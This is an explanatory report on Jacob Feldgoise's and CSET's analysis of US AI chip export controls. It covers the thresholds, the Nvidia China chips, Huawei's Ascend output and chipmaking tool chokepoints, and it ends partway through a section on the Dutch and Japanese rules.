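# Jacob Feldgoise on the effectiveness of AI chip export controls and allied coordination

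## Who Jacob Feldgoise is and what the US controls restrict

Jacob Feldgoise is a senior data research analyst at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. He studies the supply chains behind AI chips (processors built for the large parallel calculations that train and run AI models), US export controls on those chips, and the supply of skilled workers in emerging technologies. CSET's profile of him lists a degree from Carnegie Mellon University, a Boren scholarship in China and a junior fellowship at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Nearly all his work on chips is collaborative, most of it with his CSET colleague Hanna Dohmen. The two have written explainers of new rules, data analyses of the market for chipmaking tools, and a formal response to a proposed Commerce Department rule. They also wrote a 2024 *Foreign Affairs*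 article, "The Limits of the China Chip Ban", with the political scientist Charles Kupchan. Feldgoise often gives interviews to news outlets, including Bloomberg, the BBC, CNN and NPR. His newest report, with Dohmen and Kyle Miller, assesses ways of checking where exported chips end up. Tavenner (2026) interviewed him about it in October for *Should We Track AI Chips?*.

An export control is a rule that requires a government licence to send certain goods, software or technology abroad. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the rules on AI chips. Since 2022, Feldgoise and his coauthors have mostly studied what those rules cover and whether they achieve the goals BIS has stated.

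### How a chip gets made, and where a licence can stop it

Engineers at a company such as Nvidia or AMD lay out a chip's circuits with specialised software, then send the finished design to a factory as a file. In *Where the Chips Fall*, published by their Washington think tank, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), Barath Harithas and Andreas Schumacher name just three leading suppliers of that software: Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA. The US government can require a licence for both the software and the file.

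The factory needs chipmaking tools, which print circuit patterns onto silicon wafers (lithography), deposit and etch layers of material, and inspect the result. The main suppliers include ASML in the Netherlands, Tokyo Electron in Japan, and Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States. Because there are few suppliers and they are based in only a few countries, a handful of governments can keep a buyer out of the market. The machines also need installation and servicing, so these governments can restrict the work their countries' engineers do for a customer after the sale.

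Most fabrication takes place at foundries, factories that make chips to other companies' designs. TSMC in Taiwan is the most important one for AI chips. Nvidia has no chip factories, so a US control on fabrication has to bind a foreign manufacturer.

Finished chips then go into servers, and servers go into data centres, sometimes by the thousand. Feldgoise explained to Tavenner that a chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user. BIS can require a licence based on the chip, the destination or the buyer, but each extra seller makes the real buyer harder to identify. A customer can also rent a chip in somebody else's building and run software on it without any hardware crossing a border.

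The United States acts at several of these points because Chinese companies could get around a control at only one. If they cannot buy finished chips, they can design their own and hire TSMC to make them. If TSMC refuses, they can buy chipmaking tools and make the chips in China. If the toolmakers also refuse, they can import components and try to build the tools themselves. Harithas and Schumacher read the 2022 controls as an attempt to block all of these options in advance.

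### The October 2022 rule

BIS issued the rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, on 7 October 2022, and it took effect in stages over the following two weeks. The rule gives China's military modernisation as the main reason for the controls. BIS wanted to limit China's access to advanced computing for nuclear weapons development, intelligence analysis and mass surveillance.

The rule added advanced AI chips, computers containing them, and certain tools used in advanced chip production to the list of goods that need a licence for export to China. It also introduced "US persons" controls, which required American citizens, residents and companies to get a licence to support advanced chip production in China, even when they could not tell what the chips were for. BIS argued that China deliberately blurs the line between its civilian and military industries, so a test based on what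 the seller knows would catch very little. BIS adopted a presumption of denial for most applications, meaning that it refuses them unless the applicant gives it a strong reason not to.

BIS imposed the chip control unilaterally but wrote that it would switch to multilateral controls if one of the international export control regimes adopted them for the same technology.

BIS counted a chip as advanced, and required a licence to export it, only if it reached two thresholds. Its processing speed had to be at least 4,800 on the scale explained below, and its interconnect speed, the rate at which it exchanges data with other chips, had to be at least 600 gigabytes per second. BIS reasoned that large AI models train on thousands of chips at once, so chips with slow links between them would be unsuitable for training such models.

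Nvidia quickly found a legal way around this. It sold China the A800 and H800, versions of its A100 and H100 chips with the interconnect slowed to below the limit (the A800 ran at 400 gigabytes per second). BIS concluded that such chips could "provide nearly comparable AI model training capability", and a year later it dropped the interconnect test.

### The three tests of October 2023

BIS published the replacement on 17 October 2023. Dohmen and Feldgoise analysed it that December in CSET's *A Bigger Yard, A Higher Fence* (2023), checking more than 100 chips against the new criteria. The title plays on the Biden administration's slogan of a "small yard, high fence", meaning strict controls on a few technologies. In their view, the update widened the controls considerably, since it also covered high-end gaming chips and slower data-centre chips that nobody needs for the largest AI models.

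The main measure is total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations a chip performs per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it is processing. If a chip supports several bit lengths, the highest result counts. Multiplying by bit length stops a chip from scoring better merely because it works with shorter, less precise numbers.

Buyers can get around a threshold based only on TPP by using more, slower chips. On paper, three chips rated at 1,600 add up to one rated at 4,800. Dohmen and Feldgoise thought officials probably wanted to lower the threshold to 1,600 for this reason, but that simply lowering it would also have restricted discontinued data-centre chips and ordinary gaming chips. BIS therefore added performance density, which is TPP divided by the area in square millimetres of the chip's logic circuitry, counting only circuitry made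 with modern transistor designs. Newer chips fit more computing into each square millimetre, so density is a rough proxy for how advanced a chip is.

The remaining test asks whether the company designed or marketed the chip for data centres. BIS looks at features such as high-bandwidth sockets and at press releases and datasheets. The thresholds combine like this:

| Type of chip | TPP | Performance density | Control |
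|---|---|---|---|
| Data centre | 4,800 or more | Any | Regular licence |
| Data centre | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | Regular licence |
| Data centre | 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 | Lighter control |
| Data centre | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to 5.92 | Lighter control |
| Other | 4,800 or more | Any | Lighter control |

Under the lighter control, an exporter to China must apply to BIS at least 25 days before shipping, while sales to most other places need no licence. Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming chip falls under this control. A manufacturer cannot avoid the controls by splitting one big chip into several small ones on the same circuit board, because BIS counts all the chips on a board together.

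But fixed thresholds become outdated. By August 2024, the US thresholds had begun to cover general-purpose processors, which the Biden administration probably never meant to control, as CSET noted in a follow-up, *A Growing Yard*.

### The H100 and the H20

By its commonly cited specifications, Nvidia's H100 performs roughly 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Multiplying by 16 gives a TPP of about 15,800, more than three times the 4,800 threshold. The logic die measures 814 square millimetres, so the density is about 19.4, also more than three times the limit of 5.92. Either result is enough to require a regular licence for the H100.

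The H20, which Nvidia designed for China after the 2023 update, performs about 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second. That makes its TPP 148 × 16, or 2,368. On a die of the same size its density comes to 2.9. Both figures are far below the regular-licence thresholds. What gives the design away is the lighter control, where the H20 misses the TPP threshold of 2,400 by 32 points and the density threshold of 3.2 by about a tenth. Under the 2023 tests Nvidia could ship it to China with no licence at all. (Richard Windsor, an analyst quoted in Mobile World Live's *Nvidia to write off $5.5B as US expands chip curbs*, put the H20 at 14 per cent of the throughput of Nvidia's high-end chip. The figures here give 15 per cent.)

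The H20 repeated the A800 episode. Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, had warned that if a company redesigned a chip around a cut line to enable AI work, "I'm going to control it the very next day." The US did not control the H20 until April 2025, under another administration. NVIDIA (2025) disclosed that the new licence requirement covered the H20 and any chip matching its memory bandwidth, its interconnect bandwidth or a combination of them. Memory bandwidth is the rate at which a processor can fetch data, and neither TPP nor density measures it. The requirement also brought back interconnect speed as a criterion, which BIS had dropped in 2023 as too easy to game.

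### Where the chips may go

The 2022 chip controls applied to China and Macau. The 2023 update added 43 countries, most of them in the Middle East, Africa and Central Asia, because BIS feared that Chinese buyers would obtain chips through third countries. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) sets a presumption of approval for most license applications for the added countries, unless the buyer belongs to a company based in China, Macau or another place under a US arms embargo.

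That exception is part of what is often called the headquarters rule, and Dohmen and Feldgoise described it as the first time BIS had used the location of a buyer's headquarters to prevent circumvention. It applies to Chinese companies' subsidiaries in any country. In Dohmen and Feldgoise's examples, BIS would probably refuse a licence to send H100s to an Alibaba subsidiary in Saudi Arabia but approve one for a subsidiary of the French company OVHcloud there. A Tencent subsidiary in Germany would also need a licence, although no other buyer there would. BIS wanted to keep Chinese companies from building data centres abroad and training their models there. But the rule covered only purchases, and they pointed out that the same subsidiaries could still rent the chips from an American cloud company.

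The rules also cover chips that never enter the United States. A foreign direct product rule applies US export law to an item made abroad if its maker used certain US technology, software or equipment. BIS created one for advanced computing in 2022 and widened it in 2023 to cover the added countries. Without it the chip controls would hardly work, because factories outside the United States make most of the AI chips that American companies sell abroad.

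A company headquartered in China also needs a US licence to send TSMC the design file for a controlled chip if it used American design software. Dohmen and Feldgoise wrote that foundries have no technology for determining a chip's TPP or density from its design file, so they rely largely on what the customer tells them. BIS therefore treats it as a warning sign if a product will contain more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory (fast memory stacked beside the processor), and the foundry must then investigate further.

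The countries covered have changed since then. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme. In May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, which left exporters unsure which older requirements still applied. A year later BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed that the headquarters rule had applied all along. In November 2026 BIS rescinded most of the diffusion rule, restored the licence requirements for the 2023 country groups and added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

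### From refusal to case-by-case review

The thresholds determine only whether an exporter needs a license. BIS decides whether to grant one under its review policy, which had its largest change in January 2026. For chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, BIS replaced the presumption of denial for China with case-by-case review, as set out in Federal Register (2026). The H200, a version of the H100 with more and faster memory, qualifies for this review. The H100 also qualifies on these figures, although Dohmen and Feldgoise had used it in 2023 as their example of a chip BIS would refuse to license.

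The conditions are strict on paper. Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half the volume shipped to American users, an independent US laboratory must test the chips before export, and the Chinese buyer must screen its own remote customers. Oddly, a Chinese company's data centre in China can now get case-by-case review for an H200, while the same company's subsidiary abroad still faces a presumption of denial.

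The main events since the H20 restriction, in order:

- 9 April 2025: The US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export the H20 to China, and NVIDIA (2025) took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and purchase commitments.
- July 2025: Nvidia announced that the government had promised to grant licences for the H20, which in practice reversed the April decision.
- August 2025: Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay the US government 15 per cent of their revenue from AI chip sales in China.
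- 15 January 2026: Case-by-case review for the H200 took effect, although in November about 600,000 of the chips were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing was withholding approval for large-scale imports, as reported in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026).
- 19 November 2026: A rule that BIS (2026) had announced four days earlier came into force, requiring a licence for chips bound for data centres that rent significant computing power to Chinese companies.

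## Can chip controls slow China, and for how long?

In *The Limits of the China Chip Ban* (*Foreign Affairs*, 24 July 2024), Dohmen, Feldgoise and Kupchan considered whether withholding some chips from China helps the United States. They predicted that the controls would do little to slow China's military, would temporarily slow its economy, and would push its chip industry to catch up sooner.

### The argument of the essay

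BIS gave a military reason for the controls. But senior officials, including Raimondo and the national security adviser Jake Sullivan, also described America's lead in AI as a source of economic strength, so Dohmen and colleagues judged the policy against both military and economic aims.

Tanks, missiles and even drones mostly run on older, well-tested processors that the 2023 rules don't restrict. Advanced chips matter more for training AI models and for design work, where they can speed up the development of missiles and weapons of mass destruction. For these purposes, China's military could use chips imported before the controls, smuggled chips, or larger numbers of slower Chinese ones. Russia kept importing American-designed chips after 2022 despite unusually broad sanctions. Controls might make these workarounds more expensive, but Beijing has a long record of paying for what it considers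 strategic.

The economy needs far more chips than the military's laboratories do. Dohmen and colleagues expected Chinese companies to run down their stockpiles and then have too few chips to spread AI widely, even with smuggled and domestic supplies. That would give the United States an edge until China could make its own advanced tools and chips. They thought this would happen "before long" but gave no date, which makes the forecast hard to test.

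The same controls can fail in one claim and work in the other because the claims involve different quantities of chips. A leak of a few thousand chips could meet a weapons laboratory's needs without making any difference to an economy.

The controls also give Chinese firms new customers. A Chinese foundry that cannot buy American machines buys Chinese ones, and the toolmaker spends the revenue on research. Dohmen and colleagues thought two technical trends would also help China: packaging several weaker chips together as one stronger unit, and building smaller AI models that need less computation. American and allied companies would lose Chinese revenue that pays for their research. The loss would be modest at first, because Nvidia could sell elsewhere every chip it didn't sell to China, but it would grow later.

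They proposed using the delay and did not call for repeal of the controls. They welcomed the $52 billion in the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 but thought it favoured incremental improvements. They wanted more money for basic research, for training workers, and for new approaches such as computing with light, processors modelled on the brain, and quantum computers. This is the weakest part of the essay, because they offered no reason to expect any of these technologies to mature before Chinese factories catch up.

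### Could 3,500 smuggled chips train a model in 11 minutes?

Dohmen and colleagues used a hypothetical case to show that even a small leak would matter. They wrote that if China's military smuggled in 3,500 H100s, about 0.25% of Nvidia's expected shipments in 2024, it could train "a relatively advanced large language model in only 11 minutes".

The number almost certainly comes from MLPerf, an industry speed test for AI hardware. NVIDIA reported that a cluster of 3,584 H100s completed the test's GPT-3 task in just under 11 minutes. But Kanter (2023), the head of the organisation behind the test, explained in slides titled *MLPerf* that the task starts from a partly trained model and continues for about 1.3 billion tokens (the word fragments that models learn from). That is 0.4 per cent of GPT-3's full training. The organisers kept the task short so that more companies could afford to take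 part.

A full GPT-3 run takes about 3.14 × 10²³ operations. A well-run training job might achieve 40 per cent of the peak speed that NVIDIA lists for the H100, or about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. At that rate, 3,500 chips would need about 2.6 days, some 340 times the benchmark time of 11 minutes. Scaling up the benchmark time to a full run instead gives 1.9 days.

GPT-3 also dates from 2020. McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, estimates that the computing power behind a frontier training run has grown 4.2-fold a year since 2018. Applying that rate to GPT-3 gives a rough idea of what the same 3,500 chips could do with newer models:

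| Training job | Operations | Time on about 3,500 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| MLPerf test | 1.4 × 10²¹ | 11 minutes |
| GPT-3 in full (2020) | 3.14 × 10²³ | 2.6 days |
| Frontier model, mid-2024 (extrapolated) | 1 × 10²⁶ | 2.2 years |
| Frontier model, mid-2026 (extrapolated) | 1.7 × 10²⁷ | 39 years |

To finish the 2026 run in 100 days, a developer would need about 500,000 H100s.

The military argument partly holds. A laboratory with 3,500 smuggled H100s could still train a model of GPT-3's size in two or three days, or more than a hundred in a year. If the Chinese military mainly wants models of that size, or smaller ones for recognising images or steering drones, chip controls will not stop it from getting them. But the example does not support the idea that a small leak of chips would produce a frontier model. The effect of the controls on the military therefore depends on how much military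 advantage the best models give. If they give a lot, the military needs hundreds of thousands of chips, just as the economy does, and the controls could slow both.

### Huawei's chip and the problem of ordinary processors

Dohmen and colleagues also expected the military to use Chinese-made chips. In June 2024, a month before the essay, CSET published an analysis of the most important of these chips, Huawei's Ascend 910B.

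TSMC made Huawei's original Ascend 910, from 2019, which performed up to 320 trillion 16-bit operations per second, about the same as Nvidia's A100. In 2020 US rules cut Huawei off from TSMC. Two years later Huawei had the 910B, which CSET believed SMIC, China's leading foundry, was making. On paper it reached 400 trillion operations per second. CSET attributed 40 trillion of the gain to a faster clock, 20 trillion to an extra calculating unit in each core, and 20 trillion to Huawei counting operations it had previously left out. Counted the same way, the older chip would have scored 340 trillion, so the real improvement was about 18 per cent. The new chip also had only 20 to 25 working cores, down from 30 to 32. CSET put this down to SMIC's low yields (the share of chips that work) or its limited capacity.

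Huawei needed at least two years to replace a restricted chip with a slightly better one. Nvidia roughly tripled performance between the A100 and the H100. CSET concluded that the controls had "almost certainly slowed" Huawei without stopping it.

Later evidence suggests that the 910B was less of a success for domestic substitution than it first appeared. According to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies (the individual pieces of silicon) from TSMC in violation of the controls, and could use them in both the 910B and its successor, the 910C. McGuire suspects that TSMC made the vast majority of the dies in both chips, and possibly all of them. Much of what looked like Chinese manufacturing in 2024 may therefore have been evasion of the controls, which is an enforcement problem and much weaker evidence of how fast SMIC was improving.

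Feldgoise faced the same dilemma in August 2024 with general-purpose processors (CPUs), which run ordinary computers and servers. He, Dohmen and the software engineer Brian Love wrote CSET's *A Growing Yard* after finding that some CPUs had crossed the AI thresholds. Manufacturers were adding circuits for multiplying matrices, the main calculation in AI, so that customers could run models without a separate AI chip. Tesla's D1 chip and three processors from the start-up Tachyum appeared to need a regular licence, while another 13 processors from Intel's Xeon line appeared to fall under the lighter control.

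If BIS exempted CPUs, Chinese companies would use them to run existing models, freeing their scarce AI chips to train new ones. If it kept the controls, the three expected Intel and AMD to disable the matrix circuits and sell the weakened chips to China. Chinese customers might then switch early to domestic suppliers such as Loongson, for fear of losing access to more American processors later. Intel earned 27 per cent of its 2023 revenue in China.

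They did not choose between the two options. They asked BIS to state its policy, and suggested how to make the control workable if it stayed. Foundries, for instance, look for high-bandwidth memory as a warning sign, and very few CPUs have any. (Feldgoise and Dohmen disclosed in the post that they also consult on semiconductor policy for the law firm Covington & Burling.)

### The case for tighter controls

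Chris McGuire, a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, wrote his analysis after the Trump administration said in December 2025 that it would allow H200 sales. He argues that China matches or surpasses the United States in data, talent, algorithms, applications and electricity, so computing power is the only real American advantage.

McGuire then compares the companies' published plans. Nvidia's best chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's in 2025 and would be 17 times as powerful by late 2027. Huawei's 2026 chips would have lower total processing performance than the 910C, perhaps because SMIC cannot make bigger ones reliably. He also tests a generous scenario in which Huawei makes 800,000 chips in 2025, two million in 2026 and four million in 2027. Huawei's total computing power still falls from 5 per cent of Nvidia's to 2 per cent. He estimates that three million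 H200s would give China more computing power in 2026 than it could produce itself in any year before 2028 or 2029.

*Why Export Controls Work* (2025), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), disputes the substitution argument. Beijing set up its national chip investment fund in 2014 and wrote self-sufficiency into its industrial plans in 2015, years before the controls. If China was going to build its own industry anyway, the controls mainly deprive that industry of the machines and memory it needs. FDD also argues that smugglers deliver small, irregular batches without warranties, which makes it hard to assemble the large, uniform clusters that training requires. This is a good answer to the 3,500-chip example for frontier models, though a patient military laboratory could probably use such batches.

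FDD is right about the history, but export controls can still speed up an effort that began before them. A Chinese company that wants the best chip for its money has little reason to buy from Huawei while Nvidia will sell to it, regardless of the five-year plan. The controls took that option away. Dohmen and colleagues had themselves credited Beijing's steady investment for part of the industry's progress, and claimed that the controls made it faster.

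### The case for looser controls

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, accepts that the US should keep advanced chips out of Chinese military systems but objects to closing the entire Chinese market to do so. ITIF's *Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership*, written in 2025 after the H20 restriction, argues that each generation of chips costs more to develop, so a company that sells only at home and to allies cannot earn enough to stay ahead. It also argues that closing the market protects Chinese rivals from competition at home.

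Nvidia made a similar case for years. Jensen Huang, then its chief executive, said in April 2026 that conceding the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country" (quoted in Technopolis News, *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit*, 2026).

Epoch AI, a research institute that thinks the controls have worked, gives the best account of how they could also help Huawei improve its software. Nvidia's software is excellent partly because leading AI developers keep finding and reporting its faults. Huawei's is years behind. DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI companies, tried to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips, could not complete a run even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia. Controls push more Chinese developers onto Ascend, where their complaints help Huawei improve. Epoch AI considers this feedback loop real but still at an early stage.

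Some of ITIF's technical evidence is weak. It said the H20's specifications were comparable to the H100's, but the H20 has only about 15 per cent of the H100's throughput. It also cited analysts who expected the 910C to match the H100, but according to McGuire, DeepSeek's researchers found that the 910C performed 60 per cent as well.

The predicted loss of research money hasn't shown up at Nvidia either. McGuire notes that the company earned 20 to 25 per cent of its revenue in China before the controls, yet in September 2025 FDD put its market value at about $4 trillion. That fits the essay's short-term forecast, but the long-term forecast remains open while the AI boom lasts.

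ITIF does want the United States, Japan and the Netherlands to keep restricting advanced chipmaking tools, because "it's much easier to control the fishing rod than the fish". So ITIF and McGuire disagree mostly about finished chips.

### What Huawei can make in 2026

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei produced 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025 and will produce 1.5 million in 2026, against 5.9 million for Nvidia. Because the chips differ so much in speed, Epoch converts both totals into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same computing power on paper. Huawei's output comes to 880,000 and Nvidia's to 23 million. Huawei's output is therefore less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's, and at most 6 per cent given the uncertainty in the estimates.

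Processing power is only part of Huawei's problem. Its chips also need high-bandwidth memory, and Chinese manufacturers are only beginning to make it in volume. Epoch AI's breakdown of the 2026 output shows how Huawei copes:

| Chip | Units | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | A slower type, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign, from stockpiles and 2025 smuggling |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese high-bandwidth memory |
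| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled high-bandwidth memory |

About a third of these chips depend on foreign memory, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out this year. With only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, Huawei would make about a million H100-equivalents in 2028, or 1 per cent of Nvidia's output. In Epoch AI's optimistic case for 2030, China would have 18 times as much manufacturing capacity for this memory, but Huawei would still make only 12 to 18 per cent of what Nvidia is likely to make in 2028.

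The window that Dohmen and colleagues described in 2024 has stayed open longer than "before long" suggested, and it probably extends past 2030. They correctly predicted that Chinese designers would turn to packaging. Huawei plans to double performance per chip in each of the next two generations, mostly by using larger dies or putting more of them in a package, and to link thousands of chips into single systems. But Nvidia is doing much the same with transistors packed about twice as densely, and the gap between the companies' best chips is growing.

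Measuring Chinese chip output as a percentage of Nvidia's can mislead, though, because Nvidia supplies most of the world and China doesn't have to match it to train a good model. On the estimate above, one frontier run in 2026 needs about 500,000 H100s for 100 days. Huawei's output for the year would, in theory, cover that with some left over. A Chinese company that gathered most of those chips in one place could attempt such a run, but few would be left for everyone else. The controls seem to limit how many such runs China can do, and how widely it can use the results, more than whether it can do one at all.

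AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (July 2025) found that restrictions on chipmaking tools had badly hurt Chinese chipmaking, while restrictions on chips had not seriously slowed improvements in Chinese models. DeepSeek did have to limit access to its R1 model, presumably because it lacked the chips to run it, which is the kind of shortage Dohmen and colleagues predicted. But media reports suggested that up to 80 per cent of China's AI chips might be unused, many of them in badly managed state-owned data centres, so a lack of chips cannot explain every delay.

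### Did H200 sales weaken China's drive for its own chips?

If controls speed up substitution, selling better chips might slow it down. The H200 was a partial test of this. It has more than six times the H20's processing power, and US rules have allowed case-by-case licences for it since January 2026.

Nvidia's sales of the licensed chips to China were small and ended quickly. It sold $2.4 billion worth in its latest quarter, then stopped shipping them and left Chinese data-centre revenue out of its forecast, according to Betz (2026) in *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*. McGuire warned of a scenario of three million chips a year, or 750,000 a quarter, and Nvidia sold far fewer than that. At that volume, $2.4 billion would mean only $3,200 a chip, a small fraction of any plausible price.

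Beijing was part of the reason Nvidia stopped selling H200s in China. It had already been accepting fewer and fewer deliveries, according to Begeek's *Nvidia met fin à ses ventes de puces H200 en Chine* (2026). McGuire had called China's earlier refusal of the H20 "almost certainly a negotiating tactic" to win access to better chips. China then got that access but still held back large-scale imports, while hundreds of thousands of H200s waited in Hong Kong. FDD's explanation, that Beijing will not accept lasting dependence on American technology, fits these events better.

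Huawei's output, meanwhile, is on course to nearly double in the same year. Nothing here suggests that H200 sales weakened the drive for Chinese chips, but the episode also doesn't show what steady sales would have done, because Chinese buyers could not count on them. After Washington's reversals on the H20 in 2025, a Chinese company planning a data centre in 2026 had good reason to expect another. In their post on CPUs, Feldgoise, Dohmen and Love had described how this fear leads customers to leave American suppliers before anyone forces them to. A new licence does little to bring those customers back, so loosening the controls now probably cannot undo the push they gave to Chinese chipmakers.

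## Chipmaking tools, Dutch and Japanese alignment, and Chinese substitutes

Huawei's output depends on the machines in SMIC's factories, and American companies do not make the most important ones. The US government can stop Nvidia from selling a chip by sending the company a letter, but to keep a lithography machine out of China, it needs the Dutch or Japanese government to cooperate, or it must claim legal authority over goods made in those countries.

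Dohmen and Feldgoise measured this dependence in *Inside Beijing's Chipmaking Offensive*, which CSET published in 2025. They compared each country's share of worldwide toolmaking revenue in 2019 and 2024. The table gives some of the 2024 shares, in per cent (dashes mark figures missing from the study):

| Type of tool | US | Japan | Netherlands | China | China's change since 2019, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
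| Lithography | – | 17 | 79 | – | About 0 |
| Deposition | 61 | 15 | 11 | 7 | +6 |
| Dry etching | 59 | 29 | – | 11 | +9 |
| Polishing | 60 | – | – | – | +8 |
| Advanced packaging | 65 | 15 | – | 7 | +4 |
| Testing of simple chips | 16 | – | – | 69 | +24 |

Deposition lays thin films on the wafer, etching carves the printed pattern into it, and polishing flattens the surface between steps. If American suppliers alone stopped selling deposition tools, Chinese factories could buy them from Japanese and Dutch suppliers, which together hold 26 per cent of that market.

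A chip factory needs every type of tool, so in principle a country that controls one irreplaceable type can stop production. American firms come closest to such control in physical vapour deposition, one way of laying down films, where they hold 86 per cent of the market. But the Chinese toolmaker NAURA increased its share of that market from 1 to 10 per cent in five years. Chinese firms have made almost no progress in lithography, where the suppliers are Dutch and Japanese. Chinese firms also held less than 1 per cent of the market for atomic layer deposition, the most precise kind of deposition and the speciality of another Dutch company, ASM.

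### What the market shares can support

The revenue figures come from the research firm TechInsights, which combines toolmakers' self-reported sales with public information and modelling. Dohmen and Feldgoise warned that market share lags behind innovation and should not be used to judge whether a company has a specific capability. A prototype on trial in a factory earns its maker little or nothing, so it barely shows up in the figures. The figures also exclude tools that a conglomerate builds only for itself.

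Country shares can also mislead because ETO, the CSET project that maintains the data, assigns each company to the country of its ultimate parent. In dry stripping tools, which remove leftover material after a lithography step, China ties with Japan for first place at 35 per cent. But the leading supplier is Mattson Technology, a US-based firm that the Chinese investor Beijing E-Town bought in 2016. The segment was also worth only about $300 million in 2024, compared with $18.5 billion for dry etching. China's 11 per cent share of dry etching was therefore worth roughly twenty times its 35 per cent share of dry stripping.

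The data don't record where each tool was sold, so it's hard to say why China's shares rose. Suppose Chinese toolmakers always supplied 15 per cent of what Chinese factories bought and exported nothing. If China's part of world purchases grew from 25 to 40 per cent, their world share would rise from just under 4 per cent to 6 per cent without any improvement in their machines. The study supports the claim that Chinese firms sell more etching, deposition and polishing tools than they used to, but it can't separate the effect of export controls from that of subsidies or a factory-building boom.

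Chinese toolmakers' share looks much larger when only the Chinese market is counted. Wang (2026), in *Chinese chip tools reach 35% of equipment installed at local fabs*, reported that Chinese tools made up about 35 per cent of those installed in the country's factories in 2025, up from 25 per cent a year earlier. Silverado (2026) puts China at about 37 per cent of the world market. If Chinese toolmakers had 35 per cent of that market and exported nothing, they would have about 13 per cent of world sales, so a third of the home market is compatible with Dohmen and Feldgoise's much smaller global shares.

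In September 2026, CSET repeated the analysis with 2025 data in *Inside Beijing's Chipmaking Offensive, One Year On* (Tavenner 2026). The web page lists Emily Tavenner as the writer, though she may only have posted it, and CSET's summary credits neither Feldgoise nor Dohmen. The paper reports that Chinese firms kept gaining in fabrication tools, above all in deposition, etching and cleaning, and ion implanters (which shoot charged atoms into the wafer to change its electrical properties). Lithography remained one of their weakest segments.

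But China lost some market share in every major category of assembly, testing and packaging tools. Dohmen and Feldgoise had treated its gains in packaging and testing as a sign that it might become an important supplier there. One bad year doesn't refute that, but it is a good reason not to assume that a five-year trend will continue unchanged.

### Why lithography is the main constraint

The 2025 study called lithography "the critical chokepoint". Bloomberg quoted the phrase in an article about China's struggle to build its own machines, according to CSET's *China Lags in Chip Lithography, Influential DC Think Tank Says*. Even in i-line lithography, an old technology for older chips, the Chinese maker SMEE had only 4 per cent of the market.

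The most advanced machines print with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. ASML is their only supplier and has never delivered one to China. Chinese factories rely on the previous generation, immersion deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, which put a thin layer of liquid over the wafer to sharpen the image. SMIC can use these to make 7-nanometre-class chips, which would otherwise require EUV, by exposing the same layer several times (multipatterning). Each extra exposure takes time and can introduce errors.

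China has started making its own immersion machines. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* reports plans for about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027, while ASML deploys roughly 130 a year. The first units will go to factories for testing. SMIC had been running an earlier Chinese prototype since September 2025, and the *Financial Times* compared its design to an ASML model from 2008. Many critical parts still come from Japan, and late deliveries from suppliers there are limiting this year's output to about five. A Chinese EUV prototype in Shenzhen produces the right kind of light but has not yet printed anything on a wafer. Beijing wants chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project told Reuters that 2030 was more realistic.

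*A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (Low, Turner and Dean, 2026) predicts a longer wait. Based on ASML's history, it estimates that China will start producing immersion machines at commercial scale in the mid-2030s and EUV machines in the late 2030s. ASML relies on 5,100 suppliers, and an EUV machine has more than 100,000 components. Five test machines in 2026 are consistent with this forecast, which concerns production at scale. If the 20 machines planned for 2027 arrive and work reliably, the mid-2030s estimate will start to look too late.

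Estimates of China's self-sufficiency in lithography also vary widely. China's semiconductor industry association reported that domestic tools made up 18 per cent of purchases in 2025, while Yole Group puts the share below 5 per cent. Most of the Chinese machines are for packaging or older chips.

### The Dutch and Japanese rules of 2023

Western governments usually agree on shared export controls through the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that draws up lists of sensitive goods, but it was little use for chipmaking tools. CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority* explains that adding an item requires the consent of every member, including Russia, and can take three years. The arrangement's founding document also forbids controls directed at a particular state.

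The Netherlands and Japan therefore imposed controls under their own legal powers. The Dutch government issued a regulation in June 2023 under an EU provision that lets member states control exports for public security. Japan used a 1949 trade law to require licences for 23 types of chipmaking tool. Both governments had announced their plans in March, but Japan began enforcing its controls only in July and the Netherlands in September, about eleven months after the American rule. Chinese buyers used the delay to import more chipmaking tools. Their imports reached $5 billion in June and July 2023, up from $2.9 billion in the same months of 2022, and most of the machines came from the Netherlands and Japan.

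The allied rules were also narrower. They listed certain machines, while BIS also restricted customers, uses and people. Kevin Wolf, a former Commerce Department official, described three gaps to a Senate committee in February 2023:

- Dutch and Japanese citizens could keep supporting advanced chip production in China, including by servicing machines, where "US persons" needed a licence.
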